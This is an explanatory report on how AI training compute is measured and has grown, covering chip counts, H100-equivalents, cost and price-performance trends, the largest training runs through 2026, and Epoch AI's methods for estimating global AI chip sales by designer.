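# The growing stock of AI chips and whether training compute can keep scaling to 2030

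## How computing power for AI is counted

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one AI model. For leading models, it has grown by a factor of four to five each year for more than a decade. Chips have improved much more slowly, and developers have made up most of the difference by buying more of them and running them longer. Whether the growth can last until 2030 depends on how many chips the factories can make, whether there is enough electricity to run them, who will pay, and how large a share of the world's chips one developer can devote to a single model.

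### Chips and training runs

An AI chip is a processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. Training a model consists mostly of multiplying and adding big tables of numbers. Most of those calculations can run at the same time, so a chip with many arithmetic units does them far faster than an ordinary computer processor. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (descended from graphics chips), Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples. Epoch AI is a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases of AI models, chips and data centres, and much of what outsiders know about AI computing comes from its estimates.

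A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is the number of these operations it performs per second, written FLOP/s. The two terms look similar but differ as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour.

Speed also depends on how precisely the chip stores each number. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles the speed. Nvidia's H100, its 2022 flagship, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 2 × 10¹⁵ on 8-bit numbers. Over the years, developers have gone from 32 bits down to 8 or even 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to go further.

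In a training run, the developer feeds a model batches of text or other data for weeks or months. The model makes predictions, and the software measures how wrong they were and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that the next predictions are slightly better. A large model does not fit on one chip. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta divided the work for Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, in four ways at once. Meta split each layer's parameters between chips, placed successive layers on different chips, gave different chips different stretches of a long text, and had whole groups of chips work on different data and synchronise after every step. Passing data between chips takes time, so chips spend part of the run waiting instead of calculating.

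Hence the third term in the formula:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time**

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the run achieves. Meta used up to about 16,000 H100s, and the run took 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. With 16-bit numbers and roughly 40% utilisation, that gives

16,000 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 0.40 × 6.2 million seconds ≈ 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

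Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵. The small gap is expected because the inputs are rounded. Meta also lists a configuration with 8,192 chips, so assuming 16,000 chips for the full 72 days may overcount slightly.

Training compute can also be estimated without knowing the hardware. For each token (a word or piece of a word), a model of this type does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, then about twice as much work to adjust its parameters, for a total of about six operations per parameter. Meta's preliminary experiments suggested that the ideal model for its budget would have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens. Six times the product of those two numbers is 4.0 × 10²⁵ operations, within about 5% of the stated budget. Outside analysts use whichever method the developer's disclosures allow.

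Utilisation of 40% is respectable, and it gets harder to maintain as clusters grow. When Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384, it kept the amount of text per training step the same, so each group of chips had half as much to work on between synchronisations. Utilisation fell from 43% to 41%, and the speed each chip achieved fell from 430 to 400 trillion operations per second. Doubling the number of chips therefore increased total computing speed by a factor of about 1.86.

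### What else the chips do

The same chips can train AI models and run finished ones. Running a finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks is called inference, and it competes with training for hardware. So do experiments, which include small trial runs, generating artificial training data, and developing models that are never released.

The final training run, which produces the released model, is a rather small share of what a developer spends on computing. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and $1.8 billion on inference. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs of OpenAI's released models took 9.6% of the research and development spending, or around 7% of the total. It puts the share of research and development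 spending at 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers that had to publish accounts because of their stock-market listings. The final run's share of the operations performed is probably somewhat higher than its share of spending, because experiments crash, queue and sit idle more than a final run does.

The split of computing between research and inference changes from year to year. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research the larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and research and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports. A developer can therefore make its next training run bigger without acquiring more chips, by taking capacity away from its experiments or its customers.

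### The H100-equivalent

Computing power for AI is usually expressed as a number of H100s. A simple chip count is a poor measure because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip deliveries since 2022, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion operations per second. Amazon's Trainium2 is rated at 1,299 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so a million of them count as about 660,000 H100s. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100s.

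Epoch AI picked the H100 because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and 8-bit numbers because they are now common in inference and in training at the major laboratories. The choice of format rarely changes the ranking of chips much, but it matters when converting H100-equivalents back into training compute. Meta trained Llama with 16-bit numbers, so the maximum speed of its 16,000 H100s was half the 8-bit speed used to define the unit. Ignoring this throws the estimate off by a factor of two.

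A more serious weakness is that the unit is based only on a chip's specified peak speed. A chip also needs memory fast enough to keep its arithmetic units busy, and fast links to other chips. The H800, which Denain and Wu assume MiniMax and Z.ai trained on, has the same peak speed as the H100 and therefore counts as one H100-equivalent. But its memory and connections are worse, so Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of only 15–35% for the main phase of training.

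Counting chips by peak speed can also understate growth in what they can do. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, reported that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out tasks in many steps) had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit computing power had grown 2.6 times. Newer chips had evidently become better at this work in ways that peak speed does not capture. The H100-equivalent is still the best common measure available for large totals, but it may be a poor guide to what a particular cluster can do.

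### Stock, sales and single runs

Arguments about 2030 use three quantities, all of which can be expressed in H100-equivalents. The chip stock is all the chips that have been sold and are still usable at a given date. Chip sales are the chips that manufacturers deliver in a quarter or a year. The third quantity is the number of chips used in one training run, and it is the only one of the three that goes into the formula above.

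The world's stock of AI chips is far larger than the number used by any one lab or training run. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Perhaps 16 million of those were running if chips take three months from delivery to start operating, or 12 million if they take six. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, nearly all of it rented. A year and a half earlier, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s in a 24,000-chip cluster housed in one building.

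Estimates of the stock are inexact because chipmakers do not consistently publish unit sales. Most of Epoch AI's ranges extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction from the central figure. The database also does not subtract chips that owners have scrapped. This probably causes little error while sales grow this fast, since chips delivered in the last two years make up most of the total.

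Stock and sales can also grow at different rates. Suppose manufacturers sell 1 unit of computing power in the first year, 2.5 in the second and 6.25 in the third. Sales grow 2.5 times each year, while the stock goes from 1 to 3.5 to 9.75, growing 3.5 times and then 2.8 times. If sales then stay at 6.25, the stock still rises by 64% in the fourth year. A slump in the growth of chip sales would thus take a while to show up in the number of chips available.

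### Growth rates and how the trend was found

Some sources give growth per year and others give doubling times. A yearly growth factor of *g* is equivalent to a doubling time of 12 × (log 2 / log *g*) months.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 9.1 months | 39× |
| 3× | 7.6 months | 81× |
| 4× | 6 months | 256× |
| 5× | 5.2 months | 625× |

The last column shows why the difference between four and five matters. Two forecasters who both accept "four to five times a year" can have estimates that differ by a factor of 2.4 after four years.

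Epoch AI (2026) estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, while the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of 2.5 a year. The largest training run therefore doubles every year relative to the chips sold in the same period, which cannot continue indefinitely.

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the number of operations used to train a selection of well-known AI systems since 2012. The earliest was AlexNet, an image-recognition network trained on two graphics cards for five to six days. Assuming 33% utilisation, OpenAI estimated that this took about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a direct count of the operations came within 10% of that figure. The estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, was more than 300,000 times as large. OpenAI's line of best fit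 doubled every 3.4 months, a roughly tenfold increase each year, and the company attributed most of the growth to researchers using more chips at once.

Training compute did not keep growing tenfold a year, though OpenAI had warned against being confident that the trend would end in the short term. A 300,000-fold increase over AlexNet gives about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, and seven more years of tenfold growth would have brought the largest training run to about 1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP by 2025. The largest run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly one three-thousandth of that.

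One problem with the trend line was that it ended with AlphaGo Zero, which is hard to compare with other models because it used most of its compute on simulated games. Epoch AI now leaves it out when fitting the trend at the frontier. Even without it, growth among the largest models slowed in about 2018. Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that early deep-learning experiments were small relative to existing hardware, so researchers could scale up quickly until runs reached about 10²² FLOP, after which they needed large, purpose-built clusters.

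Epoch AI's researchers first estimated in 2022 that training compute had grown by a factor of about 4 each year since 2010. With three times as many models and data up to May 2024, they found growth of 4.1 times a year for "notable" models, meaning those that were highly cited, state of the art, historically important or widely used. For frontier models, defined as the ten largest by training compute when released, the rate was 5.3 over the whole period and 4.2 after 2018. Training compute for language models grew 9.5 times a year from 2017, but mostly because they were catching up with the frontier. The largest of them reached it in 2020, and their growth then slowed to about 5 times a year. The summary "four to five times a year" comes from these fits.

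Growth of 4 to 5 times a year is a good summary of the trend in training compute, though less precise than it looks. For notable models released after February 2022, the 90% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8 times a year, which is too wide to rule out much. A more persuasive check starts from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of May 2020, which was trained with 3 × 10²³ FLOP. At 4 to 5 times a year, the largest model would have used between 1 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when GPT-4 came out, and Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵. From AlexNet in 2012 to Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, training compute grew about 4.5 times a year.

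Some of the largest AI developers are also the most secretive, and Epoch AI has only limited data on their training runs after early 2025. Its current estimate that training compute grows 5 times a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, therefore reflects the first half of the decade more than the past eighteen months.

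## More chips, faster chips or longer runs as the source of growth

A training run can grow because the developer uses more chips, buys faster ones, runs them for longer or keeps them busier. Epoch AI has measured how fast each of these grew for leading models since 2018. Using more chips contributed the most, though less than half of the total growth, and longer runs contributed almost as much. When the growth is divided instead between spending and computing power per dollar, higher spending accounts for most of it.

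### The breakdown for training runs

Epoch AI's researchers started with their database of notable models. They excluded models made by further training an existing one, then kept only frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest when released. This left 63 models from 2018 onward.

For each factor, they plotted the logarithm against publication date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on such a plot means growth by the same multiple every year, and the slope gives that multiple. They used bootstrapping to see how much the slopes depended on which models were in the data. They drew 500 random samples from the 63 models, allowing repeats within a sample, and refitted the lines to each one. The ranges below leave out the lowest tenth and the highest tenth of the results.

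| | Growth per year | Range | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 27% |
| Training compute, fitted directly | 4.17× | 3.74–4.62× | |

The shares come from logarithms because the factors multiply. Suppose one factor doubles and another quadruples. The total grows eightfold, which is three doublings, so the first factor gets credit for one third of the growth and the second for two thirds. Less convenient numbers work the same way. The natural logarithms of 1.69, 1.53 and 1.41 are 0.525, 0.425 and 0.344, which add up to 1.294, and 0.525 is 41% of that. (The three shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

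Multiplying the three yearly factors gives 3.65, less than 4.17, because some data are missing. Developers may disclose how many chips they used but not for how long, so each trend line is based on a different subset of the models. When Epoch AI multiplied the factors model by model, using only models with data on all three, the product grew by a factor of 4.27 a year. That is statistically indistinguishable from 4.17, so the three factors account for the growth. Each factor's share could still shift by a few percentage points if the records were complete.

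The ranking of these sources is only probable because the ranges for chips and training time overlap. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* accordingly describes the quantity of hardware as "likely" the most significant driver. In a separate fit to 38 language models released after 2020, training time grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 1.5, according to Epoch AI. Using 1.4 instead of 1.53 lowers the share of growth from longer runs from 33% to 28%. Longer runs will also stop adding to growth before the other sources do, because developers don't want to wait years for a model.

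The results changed little when Epoch AI's researchers varied their choices. When they used the five or fifteen largest models instead of the ten largest, the only notable change was that chip quantity's share of the growth rose to 48% with the five largest. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raised the growth in speed per chip from 1.4 to 1.6 times a year. Developers move from one generation of chips to the next in jumps, which makes a smooth curve a questionable description of chip speed, but a fit with steps gave about the same average growth.

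"Speed per chip" reflects the number format used in training as well as the chip itself. For each run, Epoch AI used the chip's peak speed in the format the developer trained with, or in the most likely format if the developer had not said. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers on the same chip would therefore count as an increase in speed per chip.

The evidence on utilisation is weak, because only 22 of the models had an estimate. Among these, utilisation rose by a factor of 1.1 a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0 to 1.2. That would account for about 7% of the growth, or possibly none, and Epoch AI left it out of the main breakdown. Utilisation could not contribute for long anyway, because a developer who started at 40% and improved by a factor of 1.1 each year would reach 100%, which is impossible, in less than ten years. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, utilisation fell slightly as the cluster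 grew.

### The breakdown for supercomputers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) studied machines instead of training runs. It covers about 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025, each on a single campus and with at least 1% of the speed of the fastest system of its time. Its growth rates are based on the 57 systems that ranked in the world's top ten by 16-bit speed when they began operating. The speed of these systems grew 2.5 times a year. The number of chips and the speed of each chip contributed equally, each growing 1.6 times a year.

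Most of the difference from Epoch AI's answer comes from measuring different things. A supercomputer has a speed but no duration, so longer runs don't contribute to its growth. Epoch AI's figures for chips and speed alone multiply to 2.4 times a year, close to the 2.5 for supercomputers. That growth splits about 60 to 40 between chips and speed, compared with 50 to 50 for supercomputers.

The two studies' estimates of annual growth in the number of chips, 1.69 and 1.6 times, are well within each other's margins of error. Their estimates for speed per chip differ more. Pilz and colleagues give a 90% interval of 1.5 to 1.7 for supercomputers, just above the range for training runs. They note that 16-bit speed for AI chips in general grew by a factor of only 1.38 a year, and think the fastest supercomputers did better because their owners filled them with the newest chips. Differences in coverage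 probably matter too. Google trained many of the largest models on its own TPUs, but few of these appear in the supercomputer data because Google publishes so little about where it installs them.

The early machines were also of a different kind. In January 2019 the leading system was Summit, a US government machine with 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips, built for scientific research across many fields. In March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 H100s and H200s. Colossus was about 57 times as fast, which is growth of only 1.9 times a year, much slower than the fitted trend for the top ten. Several large research systems from 2017 and 2018 were well above the later trend line, and including them would probably show slower growth in chip numbers. The figure of 2.5 therefore depends a good deal on starting in 2019.

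A comparison of company supercomputers alone is more relevant to training. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading company systems, measured in the fastest number format each supported, grew 3.0-fold a year. They also estimated the speed the largest training runs required by dividing training compute by run length and assuming 40% utilisation. This required speed grew 3.4-fold a year, which is not significantly faster. Multiplying the 3.0-fold growth in system speed by the 1.4-fold yearly growth in training time gives 4.2-fold, the same as the measured growth in training compute.

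Throughout those years, the largest company system was about ten times as fast as the largest training run required. A developer could have trained a much bigger model on the best machine if that machine had stopped all other work. The growth of supercomputers therefore limited how much training runs could grow, but the largest runs were still well below that limit.

All of these findings rest on limited data. The collection covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, though it includes about half of the systems that developers used for the 25 largest training runs. Two studies with different gaps in their data closely agree, which makes the findings somewhat more reliable.

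### What the growth cost

More chips cost more money, and so do longer runs, because they tie up the same chips for more of their useful life. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, estimated the training cost of 45 models that ranked among the ten largest at release. For each run, they counted electricity and the value the hardware lost during the run as better chips came out, rather than the hardware's full price. They estimated GPT-4's cost this way at $40 million, although buying the hardware would have cost about $800 million.

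On this measure, the cost of training grew 2.4 times a year from 2016 to the end of 2023, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. The purchase price of the hardware grew 2.5 times a year, and a cruder estimate from cloud rental prices gave 2.6. Cottier and colleagues had to infer the cost of TPUs because Google did not sell them, and the rate rises to 2.9 if models trained on TPUs are excluded. Their figures for individual models are accurate only to within a factor of three or four, or five for TPUs, but errors of that size have less effect on a trend that covers several orders of magnitude.

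Price-performance rose much more slowly. Cottier and colleagues list the V100 at about $11,500 in 2018 and its successor, the A100, at $15,000 in 2020. The A100 was 2.5 times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, so a dollar bought 1.9 times as much speed after two years, or just under 1.4 times as much each year. This is close to the long-run rate of 1.38 times a year in their cost model. For supercomputers, Pilz and colleagues found that hardware cost grew 1.9 times a year while speed grew 2.5 times, which implies that price-performance grew about 1.3 times a year.

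The same logarithmic method can divide growth between spending and price-performance. For supercomputers, spending accounts for 70% of the growth in speed. For training runs, a 2.4-fold annual rise in cost accounts for about 60% of a 4.17-fold annual rise in compute. The remaining factor of 1.7 a year exceeds the usual 1.38-fold improvement in price-performance. The most likely reason is that the 1.38 figure describes 32-bit arithmetic, so it excludes the large one-time gains that developers made by switching to 16-bit numbers. The two trends also start in different years.

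Training costs rose faster than the hardware costs of supercomputers mainly because the runs got longer. Pilz and colleagues also mention the growing cost of research staff, but that cannot explain any of the difference because the 2.4 figure includes only hardware and energy.

Some of the growth credited to faster chips in the earlier breakdowns came from spending more on each chip. If the cost of a supercomputer grew 1.9 times a year and its number of chips grew 1.6 times, the cost per chip, including its share of servers and cabling, grew about 1.2 times a year. More expensive hardware therefore accounts for more than a third of the gain in speed per chip.

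Estimates for individual models show much the same pattern. The compute and cost figures below are from Epoch AI, and the last column is their ratio.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost (2023 dollars) | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |

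From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute rose about 1,600-fold, while training cost rose 250-fold and compute per dollar just over sixfold. Higher spending therefore accounts for three quarters of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The most recent trend figures give a similar split. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, shows training costs growing 3.5 times a year and price-performance 1.49 times. Together these imply that training compute grows 5.2 times a year, close to the dashboard's own figure of 5, although the price-performance trend starts in 2023 and the compute trend in 2020.

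Very little of the growth would have happened if budgets had stayed constant. At Grok 4's cost per operation, GPT-3's $2 million would have bought about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is slightly less than OpenAI used for GPT-3.5 in 2022 and less than 0.5% of what xAI used for Grok 4.

### Whether better chips caused the spending

This accounting treats spending and price-performance as separate causes, but they may not be. When a dollar buys more computation, projects that used to be too expensive become worthwhile, so some of the growth in developers' budgets may be due to better chips.

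Better chips surely explain some of the increase in training budgets, but they are unlikely to explain most of it. At GPT-3's cost per operation, Grok 4 would have cost about $3.2 billion, and xAI might well have settled for a smaller model. But price-performance improved by a factor of 1.38 a year, while training costs rose by a factor of 2.4 a year. If better price-performance had caused the entire rise in costs, a 10% gain in computing power per dollar would have made developers spend about 30% more. Such a strong response to price is possible but would be unusual.

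Spending on AI chips also grew faster when their price-performance was improving slowly, the opposite of what we would expect if better value were the main reason for buying. Epoch AI estimates that from the start of 2023 to mid-2024, price-performance improved by only 6% a year, while quarterly spending rose sevenfold, from $3.8 billion to $27 billion. Over the next six quarters, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips came onto the market, price-performance roughly doubled each year, but quarterly spending rose by a factor of only 2.2, to $60 billion.

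These figures include chips for inference as well as training, and they are not conclusive. The H100 came out in late 2022 and offered about a quarter more speed per dollar than the A100, so some of the buying in 2023 may have been a delayed response to a better product. Manufacturers may also have been unable to meet demand later on. Still, an improvement of about a quarter is small compared with the sevenfold effect it would have to explain.

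Governments could buy the same chips, but the speed of the leading public supercomputers grew 1.9 times a year from 2019 to 2025, compared with 2.7 times for the leading company systems, according to Pilz and colleagues. The most expensive government machines, Frontier and El Capitan, cost about $600 million each, compared with an estimated $7 billion for Colossus. Unlike governments, companies had the prospect of selling what they trained, which gave them a reason to spend. Pilz and colleagues describe a cycle in which products such as GPT-3 and GitHub's Copilot attracted investment that paid for larger systems, and the more capable models trained on those systems attracted more users and more money.

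Cheaper computation made that cycle affordable, and without it budgets would probably have grown more slowly. But expected revenue explains the pace of spending better than price-performance does. So if investors lose confidence, growth in training compute could slow sharply even while chips keep improving on schedule.

### The largest runs since early 2025

Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model whose training compute Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate is 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly less than for Grok 4, which came out five months later. As of September 2026, Epoch AI listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run.

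xAI's lead in the records partly reflects how much it and its owner, Elon Musk, have said about their hardware. For many competing models, Epoch AI has had to work backwards from test results. Its researchers take models whose training compute they know, fit a curve relating compute to the score on each benchmark, and read off the compute that would correspond to another model's scores. When they tried this on models with known compute, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.

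Estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, differ by a factor of about three. The benchmark method gives 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) puts the cost of the model's main training phase at around $200 million, which would pay for about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP at Grok 4's cost per operation.

The method does not work for reasoning models, which produce long chains of intermediate steps before answering. These models do better on benchmarks partly because they use more compute when answering, so their scores are a poor guide to their training compute. Epoch AI therefore has no figure for OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and calls its estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "speculative".

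Reasoning models also changed what developers used their compute for. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge body of text. In post-training, the developer refines it for particular uses, for example by rewarding correct solutions to problems. Until about September 2024, pretraining typically took 100 times as much compute as post-training. Epoch AI's rough estimate is that new post-training techniques then let developers reach the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute.

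OpenAI applied these techniques to a smaller model, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT model had been about 100 times as large as the one before, and by that pattern GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model and considered this a disaster.

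By 2025 the largest models and the best ones were no longer the same. Most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The compute used in the largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year through mid-2025, but that growth came from a few models, especially xAI's.

Epoch AI expected the lull in other companies' runs to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total. Developers could then increase it only by making the whole run bigger. Estimates of training compute also depend on what is counted. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a small one, the small model's training compute arguably includes some of the large model's.

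The best evidence for 2026 is indirect. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing it gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, which helps to explain why developers publish so little. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

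One explanation is that OpenAI resumed scaling up its pretraining runs. *gw's Shortform*, by the pseudonymous commentator gw (2026), argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problems, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and had plenty of unused computing capacity for a series of larger runs. This fits what outsiders had inferred about GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But better algorithms and data also reduce loss, and gw gives them part of the credit. Nobody can convert the curve into a number of operations without knowing how much they contributed.

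Anthropic responded with its own loss curve. Kaplan (2026) published it on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and noted that laboratories rarely share such data. Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage of post-training in which models learn to solve problems by trial and reward. A developer could greatly increase its total training compute through reinforcement learning without changing the published curve.

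How fast the largest training run has grown since GPT-4 is uncertain. If no developer has exceeded Grok 4's training compute, the rate is only 2.3 times a year. If growth has continued at five times a year from Grok 4, the largest run is now about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the rate since GPT-4 is 4.3 times a year. The 2.3 figure is a minimum, and the actual rate is probably well above it, given how quickly OpenAI's loss has fallen in 2026.

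Developers have the hardware for larger runs. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. With 16-bit numbers and 40% utilisation, it could perform about 5 × 10²⁷ operations in three months if SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, devoted the whole site to a single model.

The split between number of chips, chip speed and training time is even less certain than the total compute. Researchers may be able to roughly estimate a model's compute from a benchmark score or a loss curve, but they can't tell from either whether the developer used 50,000 chips for six months or 100,000 for three.

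## The world's stock of AI chips and what makes it grow

Sales of AI chips are easier to track than training runs because most of the companies that sell them are publicly traded and report their revenue every quarter. Largely from these reports, Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, more than half of them that year. Many chips sold in 2025 contain twice as many pieces of silicon as those sold a year earlier, so whether the growth comes from more chips or better ones depends on what counts as a chip.

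### How Epoch AI estimates sales

Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips Nvidia, the largest seller, has sold from the company's revenue. Nvidia reports revenue from AI processors and servers separately from networking revenue, and its executives usually indicate how much came from each chip generation. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI subtracts a few percent for software and cloud services, allocates the rest to particular chips, and divides by each chip's estimated average price.

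In the quarter from November 2024 to January 2025, for example, Nvidia earned $11 billion from its new Blackwell chips. At about $37,000 each, that comes to roughly 300,000 chips. Two of the three months fall in the last calendar quarter of 2024, so about 200,000 of the chips count toward that quarter, close to the 201,000 in Epoch AI's table.

The revenue is public, so much of the uncertainty comes from prices. In March 2024 analysts generally put the price of an H100 at $25,000 to $40,000, but that September the research firm SemiAnalysis said Nvidia was selling it for $20,000 to $23,000. Some customers also buy complete servers, so part of what they pay is for other components. Epoch AI's central price estimate for both the H100 and its successor, the H200, is about $28,000 for 2024 and $26,000 for 2025.

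Nvidia's shipment figures are a useful check on Epoch AI's estimates. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 6 million Blackwell GPUs, not counting sales to China. Huang counted each Blackwell chip as two GPUs because it contains two pieces of silicon, so the second number means 3 million chips. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.5 million Blackwell chips. Using Huang's numbers would add about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, or 8%, to Nvidia's total, which is a small discrepancy for data of this kind.

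The close match between the Hopper count and Nvidia's figure is less impressive than it looks. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, fixing a bug in the code pushed the count above Nvidia's figure. Epoch AI then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the count back down.

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips and arranges for their manufacture. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips was $12.2 billion in its 2024 financial year. About two thirds of this came from custom AI processors, and Meta accounted for about $1 billion of that, which leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google. Neither company publishes TPU prices, so Epoch AI estimates what each model costs to make and assumes about 60% of the price is Broadcom's gross margin. A chip that costs $1,000 to make would then sell for $2,500. For the TPUv7, this method gives a price of about $12,000,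 while outside estimates range from $8,000 to $13,000.

In its first estimate for Amazon, in January 2026, Epoch AI put the number of Trainium2 chips at 2.5 million. It based this on satellite images of data centres, statements from Amazon, and assumptions about how many chips were elsewhere. Amazon announced in February that it had 1.4 million, so the estimate was too high by a factor of 1.8, more than the factor of 1.5 that Epoch AI typically allows in either direction.

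Estimates for Huawei vary even more. The US Commerce Department expected the company to make 200,000 of its Ascend AI chips in 2025, while SemiAnalysis expected about 800,000. Epoch AI chose a figure close to SemiAnalysis's estimate because it was based on much more detailed work. The database leaves out some chips, including those that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves and those of start-ups such as Cerebras. Epoch AI thinks these probably amount to less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

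The estimate of the world total is more reliable than the estimates of most of its parts, because Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the total and has the best evidence. Growth rates are more reliable than totals, because an error that affects every quarter in the same proportion doesn't change the growth rate.

### Who designed the chips

When Epoch AI launched the database in January 2026, it reported a total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Nvidia's accounts then ran only to October 2025, and the later figure of 20 million covers the whole year. Adding up Epoch AI's January table by designer gives these totals:

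| Designer | Chips sold | H100-equivalents | Share of computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 9.5 million | 11.4 million | 63% |
| Google | 5.7 million | 3.1 million | 17% |
| Amazon | 3.5 million | 1.9 million | 10% |
| AMD | 0.8 million | 1.0 million | 6% |
| Huawei | 1.3 million | 0.7 million | 4% |

The table predates Amazon's announcement. Correcting the Trainium2 count lowers Amazon's share to about 6% and raises Nvidia's to about 66%, which agrees with Epoch AI's more recent figure for Nvidia.

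The number of chips and the number of H100-equivalents were both close to 20 million, so the average chip was about as powerful as an H100. Google's chips averaged about half an H100 each. Google had 60% as many chips as Nvidia but 27% as much computing power.

The United States has received 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, and China about 10%, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

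### Why the published growth rates differ

Epoch AI has published several growth rates for AI computing power. They are easy to confuse because some describe the chip stock and others describe sales.

| Growth per year | What grew | Designers | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3× | Stock | Nvidia only | 2019–2024 |
| 3.3× | Quarterly sales | All major designers | 2022–2025 |
| About 6× | Quarterly sales | All major designers | 2023 |
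| About 2.5× | Quarterly sales | All major designers | Since 2024 |

The three rates for sales are consistent with one another. Epoch AI fitted the 3.3-fold rate (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1) to the chips sold each quarter, although it describes the rate as growth in "total available computing capacity", which sounds like the stock. The period includes the boom after ChatGPT's release, when quarterly sales rose from about 91,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2022 to 534,000 a year later. One year of sixfold growth followed by two years of 2.5-fold growth averages about 3.3-fold a year.

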